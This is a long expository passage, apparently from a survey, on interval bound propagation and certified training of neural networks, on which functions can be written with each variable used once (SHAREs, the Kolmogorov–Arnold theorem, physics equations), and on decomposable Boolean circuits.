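Neural networks rarely have such groups. In a fully connected network, each unit takes every value from the previous layer as input, so units in the same layer usually share all their inputs. Most of the networks in this section apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, to each unit's weighted sum.

It is still possible to apply interval arithmetic to a network one layer at a time, which researchers call interval bound propagation, or IBP. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, describe each interval by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds the constants b. If the inputs have centres c and radii r, the outputs have

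centres Wc + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed. Since ReLU never falls as its input rises, IBP then applies it to both ends of each interval. The resulting intervals are the inputs to the next layer.

Each weighted sum uses each of its inputs once, so the intervals after the first layer are exact. The trouble starts in the second layer, which treats the outputs of the first as independent. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two units without ReLU, and one output:

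h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, output = h₁ − h₂.

Both inputs have centre 1/2 and radius 1/2, so h₁ has centre 1 and radius 1, and h₂ has centre 0 and radius 1. Their intervals are [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. The output has centre 1 and radius 2, so IBP gives [−1, 3]. But the output equals 2x₂, which ranges only from 0 to 2. Adding a ReLU to each unit changes the interval for h₂ to [0, 1], and IBP then gives [−1, 2], while the true range is still [0, 2].

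### When propagation is tight

Mao and colleagues measure the precision of IBP by dividing the true width of the output's range by the width that IBP gives. They call this ratio tightness. It is 1 if IBP is exact, and 1/2 in the example without ReLU.

In a network with two layers of weights and no ReLU, each input reaches each output along several paths, one through each unit in between. Multiplying the weights along a path gives that path's effect on the output. They prove that IBP is tight on every box if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have effects of opposite sign. In the example, x₂ meets this condition because its effect is 1 through h₁ and (−1) × (−1) = 1 through h₂. But x₁ has an effect of 1 through h₁ and −1 through h₂, which cancel in the network, while IBP adds up their sizes.

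This is the condition for harmless sharing from the previous section, with each path counted as one occurrence of the input. It severely restricts what a network can compute. A network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights has 100 input-output pairs, and in each pair the output either rises or falls with the input. For IBP to be exact, only 19 of these directions can be chosen freely, and they determine the rest.

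Networks with random weights, as at the start of training, are far from meeting the condition. With 500 units in the middle layer, tightness is about 0.056, so IBP's intervals are about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls with the square root of the number of units, but exponentially with the number of layers. Mao and colleagues prove a formula which implies that the intervals are more than 5,000 times too wide for six layers of weights with 500 units between them. These figures are for networks without ReLU, but experiments showed the same pattern with it.

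Networks that process a sequence by feeding their state back in at each step have a similar problem, because each step acts like another layer. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) distinguishes networks whose intervals stay exact over time from those whose intervals can grow even while the true range shrinks. For example, suppose a network replaces u with 0.6(u + v) and v with 0.6(u − v) at every step. Two steps multiply both numbers by 0.72, so any initial uncertainty shrinks toward zero, but IBP multiplies the interval radius by 1.2 at every step. If both numbers start between −1 and 1, then after 20 steps they lie within 0.04 of zero, while the IBP intervals extend from about −38 to 38.

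### What no network can achieve

IBP is most often used to check that a network is robust, meaning that small changes to an input cannot alter its decision. In 2021, when progress on this seemed to have stalled, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that IBP has limits no choice of network can overcome.

They considered three points on a line. A network should give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0, and it should keep the right sign all the way to the halfway points, −1 and 1. One network that does this is

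1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 − |x|. For x between −r and r, its output is at least 1 − r, so it stays positive for every r below 1. But x occurs twice. At least one of the two ReLUs is always 0, yet IBP allows both to equal r at once and finds a minimum of 1 − 2r. It can therefore confirm the sign only when r is below 1/2.

Some other networks do better, but none can close the gap completely. Any continuous function that has the right sign up to the halfway points equals 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the IBP enclosure for some interval strictly between them contains that output. So for some interval inside the positive region, the enclosure contains 0, and IBP cannot confirm that the output is positive.

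This result is compatible with an earlier theorem, which Mirman and colleagues cite, that ReLU networks with arbitrarily precise IBP bounds can approximate any continuous function. For each r below 1, there is a network for which IBP can confirm the sign between −r and r, but no single network works for every such r.

The limits are stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the network must output 1 and −1 alternately at points two units apart. With 25 or more such points, IBP cannot confirm the right sign within a distance of 0.1 around all of them, whatever the weights. Networks with two hidden layers do not have this limitation.

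### Training a network to be easy to bound

IBP gives very loose bounds for most networks, but one can train a network to have tight bounds. Researchers mostly study this with image classifiers, which calculate a score for each class and choose the highest. The inputs are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. The box contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a fixed amount, such as 2/255. The decision is robust if the right class keeps the highest score throughout the box. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a program proves this, and standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

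Adversarial training makes a network more robust by searching each box for an image that the network handles badly and training on that image. The search may miss the worst image, so it can't prove that the network is robust. Certified training uses IBP to calculate an upper bound on the network's error anywhere in the box, and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. Weights whose effects cancel each other loosen the bound, so training tends to remove them.

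SABR, a method that combines the two, searches for a bad image and then applies IBP to a smaller box around it. Mao and colleagues compared the three approaches on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using the same small network design:

| Training | Change allowed per pixel | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
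| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

For the network adversarially trained with the smaller input changes, interval bound propagation (IBP) gives intervals about 1,000 times too wide. Training with IBP makes the intervals almost exact but lowers standard accuracy by 18 percentage points, and by 27 for the larger changes. The restriction on signs explains much of this drop, since a network that can hardly let effects cancel can compute fewer functions.

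The results for the smaller changes also show that a network doesn't need tight IBP bounds to have high certified accuracy. SABR has much lower tightness than IBP training but certifies more images, because a more precise program checks the finished network. When Mao and colleagues gradually shrank the box that SABR uses in training, both kinds of accuracy improved until tightness fell below about 0.5. But using more precise bounds during training usually gives worse results than using IBP, which earlier research attributed to those bounds making the training problem harder to solve.

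Certified training makes a network easier for a program to bound, but not easier for a person to read. Each input still affects the output along a huge number of paths. The boxes are also tiny compared with those someone would use to study a formula, such as all ages from 20 to 65. On such small boxes, only about 1% of the ReLUs can switch between zero and positive, so the network behaves almost like a weighted sum.

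### Accuracy and certification in 2026

The best recent methods use IBP more sparingly. MTL-IBP, for instance, minimises a weighted average of the IBP bound and the error on adversarial images. AD-CERT, introduced by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first trains a teacher network adversarially. It then trains a student network of the same design to give the same answers on altered images as the teacher gives on the originals, while keeping the student's IBP bound low.

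Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned the settings of older methods, such as the weight on the IBP bound, more thoroughly. Both groups used the same standard seven-layer design. For each task, the table below takes the network with the higher certified accuracy in the two groups' main results and compares its standard accuracy with that of Melis and colleagues' teacher. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet of small photographs in 200 classes.

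| Images and change allowed per pixel | Method | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy | Teacher's standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 94.0% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 65.1% | 79.2% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 35.8% | 53.7% | 73.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 30.7% | 39.8% | 46.8% |

Making the network certifiable lowers standard accuracy by less than one percentage point on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the drop is about nine points for the smaller changes and 20 for the larger ones. The teachers are more accurate but practically impossible to certify. The verifier certified none of the first ten images for any teacher within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Still, the teachers seem fairly robust. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, a strong set of attacks failed to fool the teacher on 72% of the test images.

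How much accuracy to give up is partly a choice. On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues found that reducing the weight on the IBP bound raised standard accuracy, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Kaulen and colleagues also trained a SABR network for CIFAR-10 that reached 82.0% standard accuracy and 64.1% certified accuracy with changes of 2/255. Its certified accuracy is one percentage point lower than AD-CERT's, but its standard accuracy is almost three points higher.

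Overall progress has been slow. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at roughly 60% and called it unsatisfactory. For changes of 8/255, plain IBP training with better settings reaches 35.4% certified accuracy, within half a point of AD-CERT. SortNet, a different kind of network whose design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, reached 40.4% certified and 54.8% standard accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls networks of this kind the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for changes of this size.

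The published figures are probably also too high. Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings using the test images, as is common in this field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with settings chosen on separate images, the results were worse in almost every comparison.

### Checking the finished network

Certified accuracy depends on the program that checks the network as well as on the training. Both groups used α,β-CROWN, which tracks how values depend linearly on the inputs, as affine arithmetic does. When the resulting bounds are too loose, it uses branch and bound to split the problem into cases. If a case fixes whether a particular ReLU's output is zero or positive, that ReLU is linear within the case, so linear bounds can represent it exactly.

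Splitting into cases makes a large difference. Kaulen and colleagues cite an MTL-IBP network for which linear bounds alone certified 51.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images with changes of 2/255. A full search, which splits into cases, certified 63.2% for the same network. The first figure was lower only because the bounds were too loose.

Research groups compare such programs every year in a competition with shared tasks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of tasks, using hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's aim as comparing methods by speed and by how well they handle larger problems.

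A full search is slow even for networks trained to be easy to bound. In Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos's study of training settings, checking the best MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255 took 1,311 hours at a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest. They recommend that future training methods aim for networks that a program can verify quickly, rather than rely on ever longer searches to certify a few more images.

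## Which functions can be written with each variable used once

Rule 2 makes a model's exact range easy to find, but it excludes functions that have no formula using each variable only once. How much it excludes depends on which operations a formula may contain.

### Arithmetic alone

Very few functions can be written with each variable used once if the formula can use only the four arithmetic operations. Lorkowski, Kosheleva and Kreinovich prove in *Every Function Computable by an Arithmetic SUE Expression is a Ratio* that any such formula equals a ratio of two multilinear functions. A function is multilinear if it is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so 3 + 2x − xy is multilinear and x² is not. For example, the single-use formula (x + y)/z − w equals the ratio (x + y − wz)/z.

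The proof works up the expression tree. A variable x equals x/1, which has the required form. Now suppose that two components equal N₁/D₁ and N₂/D₂, where all four functions are multilinear. Their sum is

(N₁D₂ + D₁N₂)/(D₁D₂).

Because the components have disjoint variables, none of these products multiplies a variable by itself, so the numerator and denominator are still multilinear. If both components contained x, the products could contain x². The same argument works for subtraction, multiplication and division.

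If a formula uses only arithmetic and each variable once, fixing every variable except x reduces it to (ax + b)/(cx + d) for some numbers a, b, c and d. On any interval where cx + d is never zero, this function only rises, only falls or stays constant. Such a formula therefore cannot describe a drug whose effect first grows with the dose and then shrinks.

Some multilinear functions, such as xy + yz + xz, don't have a single-use formula either. A single-use formula in three variables has to combine two of them before it uses the third, and an earlier section showed that no two variables in this function affect the output through a single quantity. Lorkowski and colleagues point out that this proof still works if formulas can also use other smooth functions of one or two variables.

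According to *Characterizing Arithmetic Read-Once Formulae*, a polynomial can be written with only addition and multiplication, using each variable once, exactly when this is still possible after we fix all but three of its variables, whichever three we keep and whatever values we choose for the rest. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that decides whether a polynomial has such a formula just by evaluating it at chosen inputs.

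### What curves add

Shape functions allow far more, since s(x) can be x² or any other curve. But a transparent SHARE with two inputs contains only one arithmetic operation, so it must have the form

f(x, y) = s₀(s₁(x) ∘ s₂(y)),

where ∘ is +, −, × or ÷, and any of the three curves may be missing.

A smooth function of this form has to pass a test that Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, use in a symbolic regression program. Take the case of addition. The partial derivative of f with respect to x is s₀′ × s₁′(x), and the one with respect to y is s₀′ × s₂′(y). Dividing the first by the second cancels s₀′ and leaves

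s₁′(x)/s₂′(y),

which is a function of x alone times a function of y alone. For multiplication, the ratio is (s₁′/s₁) × (s₂/s₂′), which splits in the same way, and subtraction and division work similarly. Conversely, if the ratio splits and neither derivative is zero, the function has a formula of this form at least near the point in question.

The test can reveal single-use formulas that are hard to spot. One of the equations that Udrescu and colleagues tried is

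z = y√(1 − x²) + x√(1 − y²),

which uses each variable twice. The ratio of its derivatives is √(1 − y²)/√(1 − x²), so it passes. In fact, z = sin(arcsin x + arcsin y).

Their program does not need the formula in advance. It trains a neural network on the data, calculates the network's derivatives, and scores how far their ratio is from splitting. If the score is low enough, it looks for the three one-variable functions separately, which is much easier than searching for the whole formula.

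### The law of cosines

The law of cosines gives the third side of a triangle from the other two sides, x and y, and the angle θ between them:

√(x² + y² − 2xy cos θ).

Both x and y occur twice, and no rewriting can avoid this. To see why, fix the angle at 60°, where the cosine is 1/2. If the full formula had a single-use version, then so would the remaining function, √(x² + y² − xy). The ratio of its derivatives is

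(2x − y)/(2y − x).

If this ratio were a function of x times a function of y, changing x from 4 to 5 would multiply it by the same factor for every value of y. When y is 4, the ratio goes from 1 to 2, a factor of 2. When y is 3, it goes from 2.5 to 7, a factor of 2.8. The factors differ, so the ratio can't be written as a function of x times a function of y.

At 90°, the last term disappears and leaves √(x² + y²), which uses each side once. At 0°, the formula becomes the absolute value of x − y, which also uses each side once. Nearly every other angle causes the same problem as 60°.

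Whether a quantity can be written with each input used once can depend on which inputs we choose. The law of cosines also gives the distance between two points if we know each one's direction and distance from the origin, but it uses both of those distances twice. If we know the points' horizontal and vertical coordinates instead, the distance between them is √((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)²), which uses each input once.

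For functions with more inputs, *PDE constraints on smooth hierarchical functions computed by neural networks* (Filom, Kording and Farhoodi, 2020) describes a test for a whole expression tree. The test, which first appeared in *On functions computed on trees* (2019), applies the derivative-ratio check from the previous section to every pair of variables that the tree combines before bringing in a third. The function xyz + x + y + z fails for every possible tree. For example, the ratio for x and y is (yz + 1)/(xz + 1), which depends on z.

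A function that passes this test may still not be expressible as a SHARE, because the test allows each node of the tree to be any smooth function of its inputs, while a SHARE can use only arithmetic and curves. Even with this extra freedom, xy + yz + xz can't be written with each variable used once. Filom and colleagues cite an older result that it can't be written as g(f(x, y), h(x, z)) for any continuous functions f, g and h, even though this form uses x twice.

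### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

This is consistent with the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, from an earlier section, even though that theorem builds every continuous function of n inputs from curves and addition. Each of the 2n + 1 terms in its formula applies a curve to a sum of one curve per input, so a single term uses each variable once and obeys Rule 2. Only adding the terms breaks the rule, because they all contain the same variables.

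That last addition makes a large difference. Buck (1982) proves in *Nomographic functions are nowhere dense* that close to any continuous function there is another that a single term cannot approximate beyond a certain accuracy, however flexible its curves are. Every transparent SHARE with two inputs amounts to a single term if any components it multiplies or divides keep the same sign, since logarithms turn products into sums. Five terms are enough for every continuous function of two inputs, but each input then occurs five times, which Rule 2 forbids.

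The theorem's curves may also be hard to read. Filom and colleagues note that the curves can't always be smooth, even when the function is. In refined versions of the theorem, the inner curves don't depend on the function, so a reader would learn nothing about a particular model from plotting them.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) learn layers of such curves from data. A reader can plot every curve but cannot analyse the sums independently, because each input normally feeds several of them.

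### Counting physics equations

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's main evidence that Rule 2 allows enough functions is that, by their count, 86 of 100 physics equations fit it. The equations come from a database that Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) compiled for *AI Feynman* from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a university course. Many of them, such as E = ħω for the energy of a particle of light, use each variable once as written. Others need rewriting, such as the relativistic momentum m₀v/√(1 − v²/c²), which uses v twice. For positive v, it equals m₀/√(1/v² − 1/c²), which uses v once.

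Applying the tests above to the whole list gives 85, one fewer than their count. The 15 equations that fail include the law of cosines, the normal distribution with a variable width, and Planck's formula for the radiation of a hot body. Another is the centre of mass of two objects:

r = (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂)/(m₁ + m₂).

This is a weighted average of the positions r₁ and r₂, with the masses as weights. Weighted averages are also common outside physics. A course grade based on two exams has the same form, so if the weights vary between courses, no formula that uses each variable once can calculate it.

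Two of the 15 fail only because the database treats the speed of light, c, as a variable. One is the rule for adding velocities in relativity, (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²). With c fixed at 1, this equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v), which uses u and v once each. The other is the energy of a moving object, mc²/√(1 − v²/c²), which becomes m/√(1 − v²). *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) lists this treatment of natural constants among the database's limitations.

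Textbook physics may not be a good guide to other data. Udrescu and Tegmark chose the most complex equations they could find, but left out any with derivatives or integrals. They observe that functions in physics often split into a sum or product of two parts with no variables in common, which is what Rule 2 requires at the top of the tree. They say the cause of this pattern is still controversial and not fully understood, so there is little reason to expect it in, say, hospital records. Physicists have also had centuries to find the quantities that make their equations simple.

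The data for the equations are also unusually tidy. Udrescu and Tegmark drew each input at random, usually between 1 and 5, so the inputs fill a box.

Single-use formulas do turn up elsewhere. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for finding patterns in DNA sequences, used ordinary symbolic regression to predict a signal for polymerase, an enzyme that copies genetic material. The search had no rule against repeated variables, but the formula it found uses each of its four features once:

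prediction = a/3.23 − b + exp(c + 1.07 − d) + 1.46.

However, two of the features are linked. Feature a measures how often the letter C is followed by G near the centre of the sequence, and feature c counts the same pair along with three others. The formula obeys Rule 2, but interval arithmetic would include combinations of a and c that cannot occur, as with height and weight in an earlier section.

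### Tests on simulated data

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar tested SHAREs on three simulated problems.

The first problem was about the risk scores of breast cancer patients. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar redrew three curves from a published GAM, for age, body mass index and the number of lymph nodes examined, and added them up to get scores for 200 simulated patients. They trained on half of the patients. With three curves, their program found the correct additive form and reached an R² of 0.999. With a fourth curve, applied to the total, R² fell to 0.989. The larger formula can represent every function the smaller one can, so the drop must come from imperfect training.

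The program had only 100 data points for torque, the turning force τ = rF sin θ. With one curve, it found τ = rF s(θ), with an R² of 0.999, and the plot of s closely matches a sine. With three curves, it found τ = s₁(r) s₂(F) s₃(θ), where s₁ and s₂ are nearly straight lines. Replacing them with fitted lines gives −(0.98r + 0.07)(F + 0.02) s₃(θ), which is close to the original law.

On the heated-water problem from an earlier section, with 1,000 training points, the SHARE s₁(E/m + s₂(t₀)) reached an R² of 0.999, compared with 0.758 for a GAM and 0.875 for a GA2M. The best formula from symbolic regression reached 0.867 and contained cosines, logarithms and exponentials nested inside one another. Even a SHARE with a single curve, s₁(E/m + t₀), reached 0.970.

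The curve s₁ also gave good estimates of the physical constants in the simulation. The slopes of its rising parts show how much energy it takes to warm the water, and the lengths of its flat parts show how much it takes to melt or boil it:

| Energy needed, in calories per gram | Estimate from the curve | True value |
|---|---|---|
| To warm ice by 1 °C | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| To warm liquid water by 1 °C | 1.01 | 1.00 |
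| To warm steam by 1 °C | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| To melt ice | 78.85 | 79.72 |
| To boil water | 540.91 | 540.00 |

These tests favoured SHAREs, because all three true functions obey Rule 2. In the water problem, warming ice by one degree takes half a calorie per gram, so the final temperature depends only on E/m + 0.5t₀. A single curve applied to that sum gives the exact answer. The symbolic regression program could use only arithmetic, logarithms, exponentials and cosines, none of which easily produces a curve with flat stretches and sharp corners. The results show that a transparent SHARE can be found when one fits, but not how well a SHARE would approximate a function such as the law of cosines. On that equation, a GAM reached an R² of 0.298, a GA2M 0.902 and XGBoost 0.983.

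### Tests on real data

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar also tried four small public datasets where the task is to sort cases into two classes. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case from one class above a random case from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | banana | cancer | breast | diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.555 | 0.595 | 0.997 | 0.850 |
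| GAM with splines | 0.804 | 0.650 | 0.992 | 0.862 |
| GAM with decision trees | 0.800 | 0.645 | 0.995 | 0.857 |
| GA2M | 0.957 | 0.651 | 0.997 | 0.847 |
| XGBoost | 0.800 | 0.652 | 0.995 | 0.847 |
| SHARE | 0.915 | 0.668 | 0.998 | 0.846 |

On three of the datasets, the SHARE performs about as well as the other models. Its lead on "cancer" is smaller than the variation between runs, and on "breast" even logistic regression is almost perfect. These datasets provide little evidence about how much Rule 2 reduces performance, because models that can use interactions do hardly better on them than models that can't.

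The "banana" dataset is more informative. It has only two inputs, so a GA2M can show any interaction between them on one heat map, while a SHARE is limited to the two-variable form above. The SHARE does much better than the GAMs but worse than the GA2M, scoring 0.915 against 0.957. The limits of the two-variable form could explain this gap, but so could an imperfect search. XGBoost's score is suspiciously low, no better than the GAMs' even though it can model interactions. The automatic tuning may have chosen trees with a single split, which would make the model additive.

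The SHAREs were also slow to fit. Each fit took between 874 and 7,536 seconds (about 15 minutes to just over two hours), while none of the other methods needed more than seven seconds. On "breast", the SHARE took about 14,000 times as long as the slowest alternative. Fitting is slow because the program trains new neural networks for almost every formula it considers, and in these tests it went through ten generations of 100 formulas. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar describe the program as an illustration that does not scale to larger datasets, and suggest speeding it up by using curves with fewer adjustable numbers.

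### Other readable models

Several newer kinds of model are also meant to combine readable parts, but their designs focus on making each part readable, and the parts can share variables.

*MorphingNet* (2026) is a network whose units change their function gradually during training, for example from an exponential into a fading wave. Like a KAN, it learns the shapes of its functions from data, but each shape is a closed-form expression that a user can plot and simplify. It recovered the original formula in 96 of 104 test problems whose functions were in its library. Its formulas had a median of 7 operations and 10 constants, against 16 of each for Operon, a symbolic regression program. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) is a related attempt to bring symbolic formulas into KANs. A closed-form expression can still repeat a variable, so anyone who wants exact ranges has to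 check each formula separately.

Li (2026), in *Compositional Function Networks*, builds models from a library of familiar functions, such as bell curves, sine waves and polynomials. These models break Rule 2. One way to combine functions is to apply several to the same inputs in parallel. The model for diagnosing breast cancer feeds all 30 inputs into seven functions and takes a weighted sum of the results, so every input occurs at least seven times. Another way is to use some functions to set the weights of the others at each point. The result is a weighted average, like the centre of mass, except that the weights and the values being averaged depend on the same inputs.

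Li argues that the models are transparent because the settings of each function have a clear meaning, such as the centre and width of a bell curve. But a reader who understands all seven functions in the cancer model still doesn't know which combinations of their outputs can occur.

The networks are fast and accurate on small datasets. The breast cancer model took about two seconds to train and test and classified 98.7% of the test cases correctly, compared with 97.4% for a GAM-type model and 95.6% for XGBoost. But there were only about 114 test cases, so its lead over the GAM-type model is one or two patients.

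## Which other questions can be answered part by part

Besides the range of a model's output, a reader may want to know which inputs give the highest output, whether the output always rises with age, or what the output is on average. Rules 1 and 2 help with such a question only if the answer for each component follows from the answers for the parts below it. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar expect this to hold for a function's range and for whether the function rises or falls.

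The table gives the answers to four questions, assuming that curves are continuous, no divisor's range contains zero and, for averages, the inputs are statistically independent.

| Question | Rule 1: from f to s(f) | Rule 2: from f and g to f + g, f − g, f × g or f ÷ g |
|---|---|---|
| What is the range? | Yes | Yes |
| Which inputs give the highest and lowest output? | Not always | Yes |
| Does the output rise or fall with x? | Not always | Yes, given the ranges |
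| What is the average output? | No | Yes, except for ratios |

### Best inputs and directions

The exactness theorem covers the range. To find the best inputs, a reader can note which inputs make each component lowest and highest, as in the earlier worked example. Under Rule 2, the reader then only has to combine these inputs, because an arithmetic operation reaches its extremes when both components are at an extreme.

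A curve can reach its highest or lowest value in the middle of its input range. In (x + y − 1)², with x and y between 0 and 1, the part inside the brackets ranges from −1, at x = y = 0, to 1, at x = y = 1. The square is lowest when the brackets equal 0, which happens at neither of those inputs. The reader has to work back down the tree, using the earlier method for producing a chosen output, to find inputs that make the brackets 0, such as x = 0.3 and y = 0.7. The search then takes one pass up the tree to find the ranges and one pass down to find the inputs.

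Finding the direction of a product also requires the ranges, because multiplying f by g keeps the direction of f if g is positive and reverses it if g is negative, as in the earlier check for harmless sharing. Under Rule 2, g does not depend on x, so if g can have either sign, it can have either sign at the same values of f, and the product has no single direction.

Under Rule 1, the direction of s(f) follows from that of f as long as s only rises or only falls over the range of f. If s turns somewhere in that range, the reader may get no answer even though there is one. For example, if x is between 0 and 1 and y is between −1 and 1, (xy)² never falls as x rises, because it equals x²y². Working part by part doesn't show this. As x rises, xy rises if y is positive and falls if y is negative, and the square falls over the negative part of the range of xy and rises over the positive part. The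 two reversals always happen together and cancel out, but a reader who checks each part separately would conclude that (xy)² has no single direction. An answer of "rises" or "falls" reached this way is therefore always right, while "neither" may be wrong once a curve is involved.

### Why averages fail under Rule 1

An average depends on how likely each input is, as well as on the box. If the inputs are independent and f and g have disjoint variables, the average of f × g is the average of f times the average of g, because g takes its values with the same probabilities whatever value f has. This can fail when f and g share variables. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average is 1/2, so the product of the averages is 1/4, but the average of x·x is 1/3. The average of f + g is always the sum of the averages, even if f and g share variables.

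Curves cause the trouble. The table compares two components, with x and y independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Component | Range | Average | Average of its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | [0, 1] | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| (x + y)/2 | [0, 1] | 1/2 | 7/24 |

The components have the same range and the same average, but their squares have different averages. So no method can work out the average of s(f) from the range and average of f alone. Ratios have the same problem, since dividing by g means multiplying by the curve 1/g. If y is spread evenly between 1 and 3, its average is 2, but the average of 1/y is about 0.55, not 0.5.

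A formula's average can still be found part by part when a curve acts directly on an input, because the curve's average takes a single calculation. In the earlier worked example, the formula was (x₁ + 2)·x₂ − x₃². If x₁ is spread evenly over [0, 1] and the other two inputs over [−1, 2], the average of x₁ + 2 is 2.5, the average of x₂ is 0.5, and the average of x₃² is 1. The formula's average is therefore 2.5 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.25. Squaring the average of x₃ instead would give 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, which is four times the correct average.

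Curves higher up the tree can make the exact average very hard to find. Logistic regression, one of the most widely used models, applies the sigmoid curve to a weighted sum of the inputs, so it obeys both rules and its range is quick to calculate. But *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding its average output is #P-hard, even if all inputs are equally likely. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, which computer scientists believe is harder than finding one.

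Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. The idea is easier to see with a step in place of the sigmoid. Suppose three yes-or-no inputs have weights 1, 2 and 3, and the model outputs 1 if the total weight of the "yes" inputs is at least 3, and 0 otherwise. Five of the eight possible inputs reach 3, so the average is 5/8. If the step is at 4 instead, the average is 3/8. The difference is 2/8, so two of the eight inputs have a total of exactly 3. These are 3 alone and 1 + 2, the two halves of an even split. Anyone who could average such models quickly could also quickly count the even splits of any list.

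A reader can get around this failure by carrying more information up the tree. If they know every value that f and g can take and how likely each one is, they can work out the same for s(f) and, under Rule 2, for f + g and f × g. The list of values may double with each yes-or-no input, but it stays short if the weights are small whole numbers, because many combinations of inputs then have the same total. For this reason, Bassan and colleagues' study of GAMs suggests that rounding a model's coefficients can make hard questions about it manageable.

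In practice, an estimate is often enough. The outputs of a logistic regression lie between 0 and 1, so the average output over 10,000 random inputs is almost always within 0.02 of the true average, no matter how many input variables the model has. Random sampling gives no such assurance about the highest output, which may occur in a tiny corner of the box. The two rules are therefore most useful for questions about the highest output.

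### Decomposable circuits

Logic has a version of Rule 2. A Boolean circuit takes inputs that are true or false and combines them with "and", "or" and "not". *Compiling Knowledge into Decomposable Negation Normal Form* (Darwiche, 1999) introduced circuits in which "not" applies only to single variables and every "and" joins parts with disjoint variables. The condition on "and" is called decomposability.

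Decomposability makes it easy to tell whether a circuit is satisfiable, meaning that some input makes it true. An "or" is satisfiable if at least one of its parts is. An "and" is satisfiable if all of its parts are, because the parts share no variables and so the inputs that satisfy them can be combined. A program can therefore check the circuit in one pass from the bottom up, in time proportional to its size. Without decomposability, this method can give the wrong answer, because "A" and "not A" are each satisfiable but "A and not A" is not.

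Unlike Rule 2, decomposability doesn't rule out any functions. Darwiche, in *On the Tractable Counting of Theory Models*, gives the example (A or B) and (not A or C), which is not decomposable because both sides contain A. It is equivalent to

(A and C) or (not A and B),

which is decomposable, although A still occurs twice. Every logical formula has a decomposable version, but the version may be too large to be practical.

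The parts of an "or" can share variables because satisfiability depends only on the maximum. If true is 1 and false is 0, "or" takes the larger of two values, so its maximum is the larger of the parts' maximums, whether or not they share variables. When they do share variables, the parts' minimums may not be enough to find the minimum of the whole. For example, "A" and "not A" each have a minimum of 0, but "A or not A" is always 1.

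Counting the inputs that make a circuit true requires a second condition, determinism, which Darwiche added later. In a deterministic circuit, no input makes two parts of the same "or" true. A program can then multiply the counts at each "and" and add them at each "or", after allowing for variables that a part doesn't mention. In the left part of the rewritten formula above, A and C must be true and B is free, which gives two inputs. The right part also gives two, so four of the eight inputs make the formula true. Adding would fail for (A and B) or C. Its parts give two and four inputs, but the correct total is five because both parts are true when A, B and C are all true. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) explains that decomposability alone is enough for satisfiability but not for counting or probabilities, which a program can compute in linear time when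 both conditions hold.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, illustrate the two conditions with a circuit that decides whether a conference accepts a paper. The paper must follow the guidelines, and it must either contain a deep theoretical result or, if it has none, offer both a new framework and nice applications:

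guidelines and (deep or (not deep and framework and applications)).

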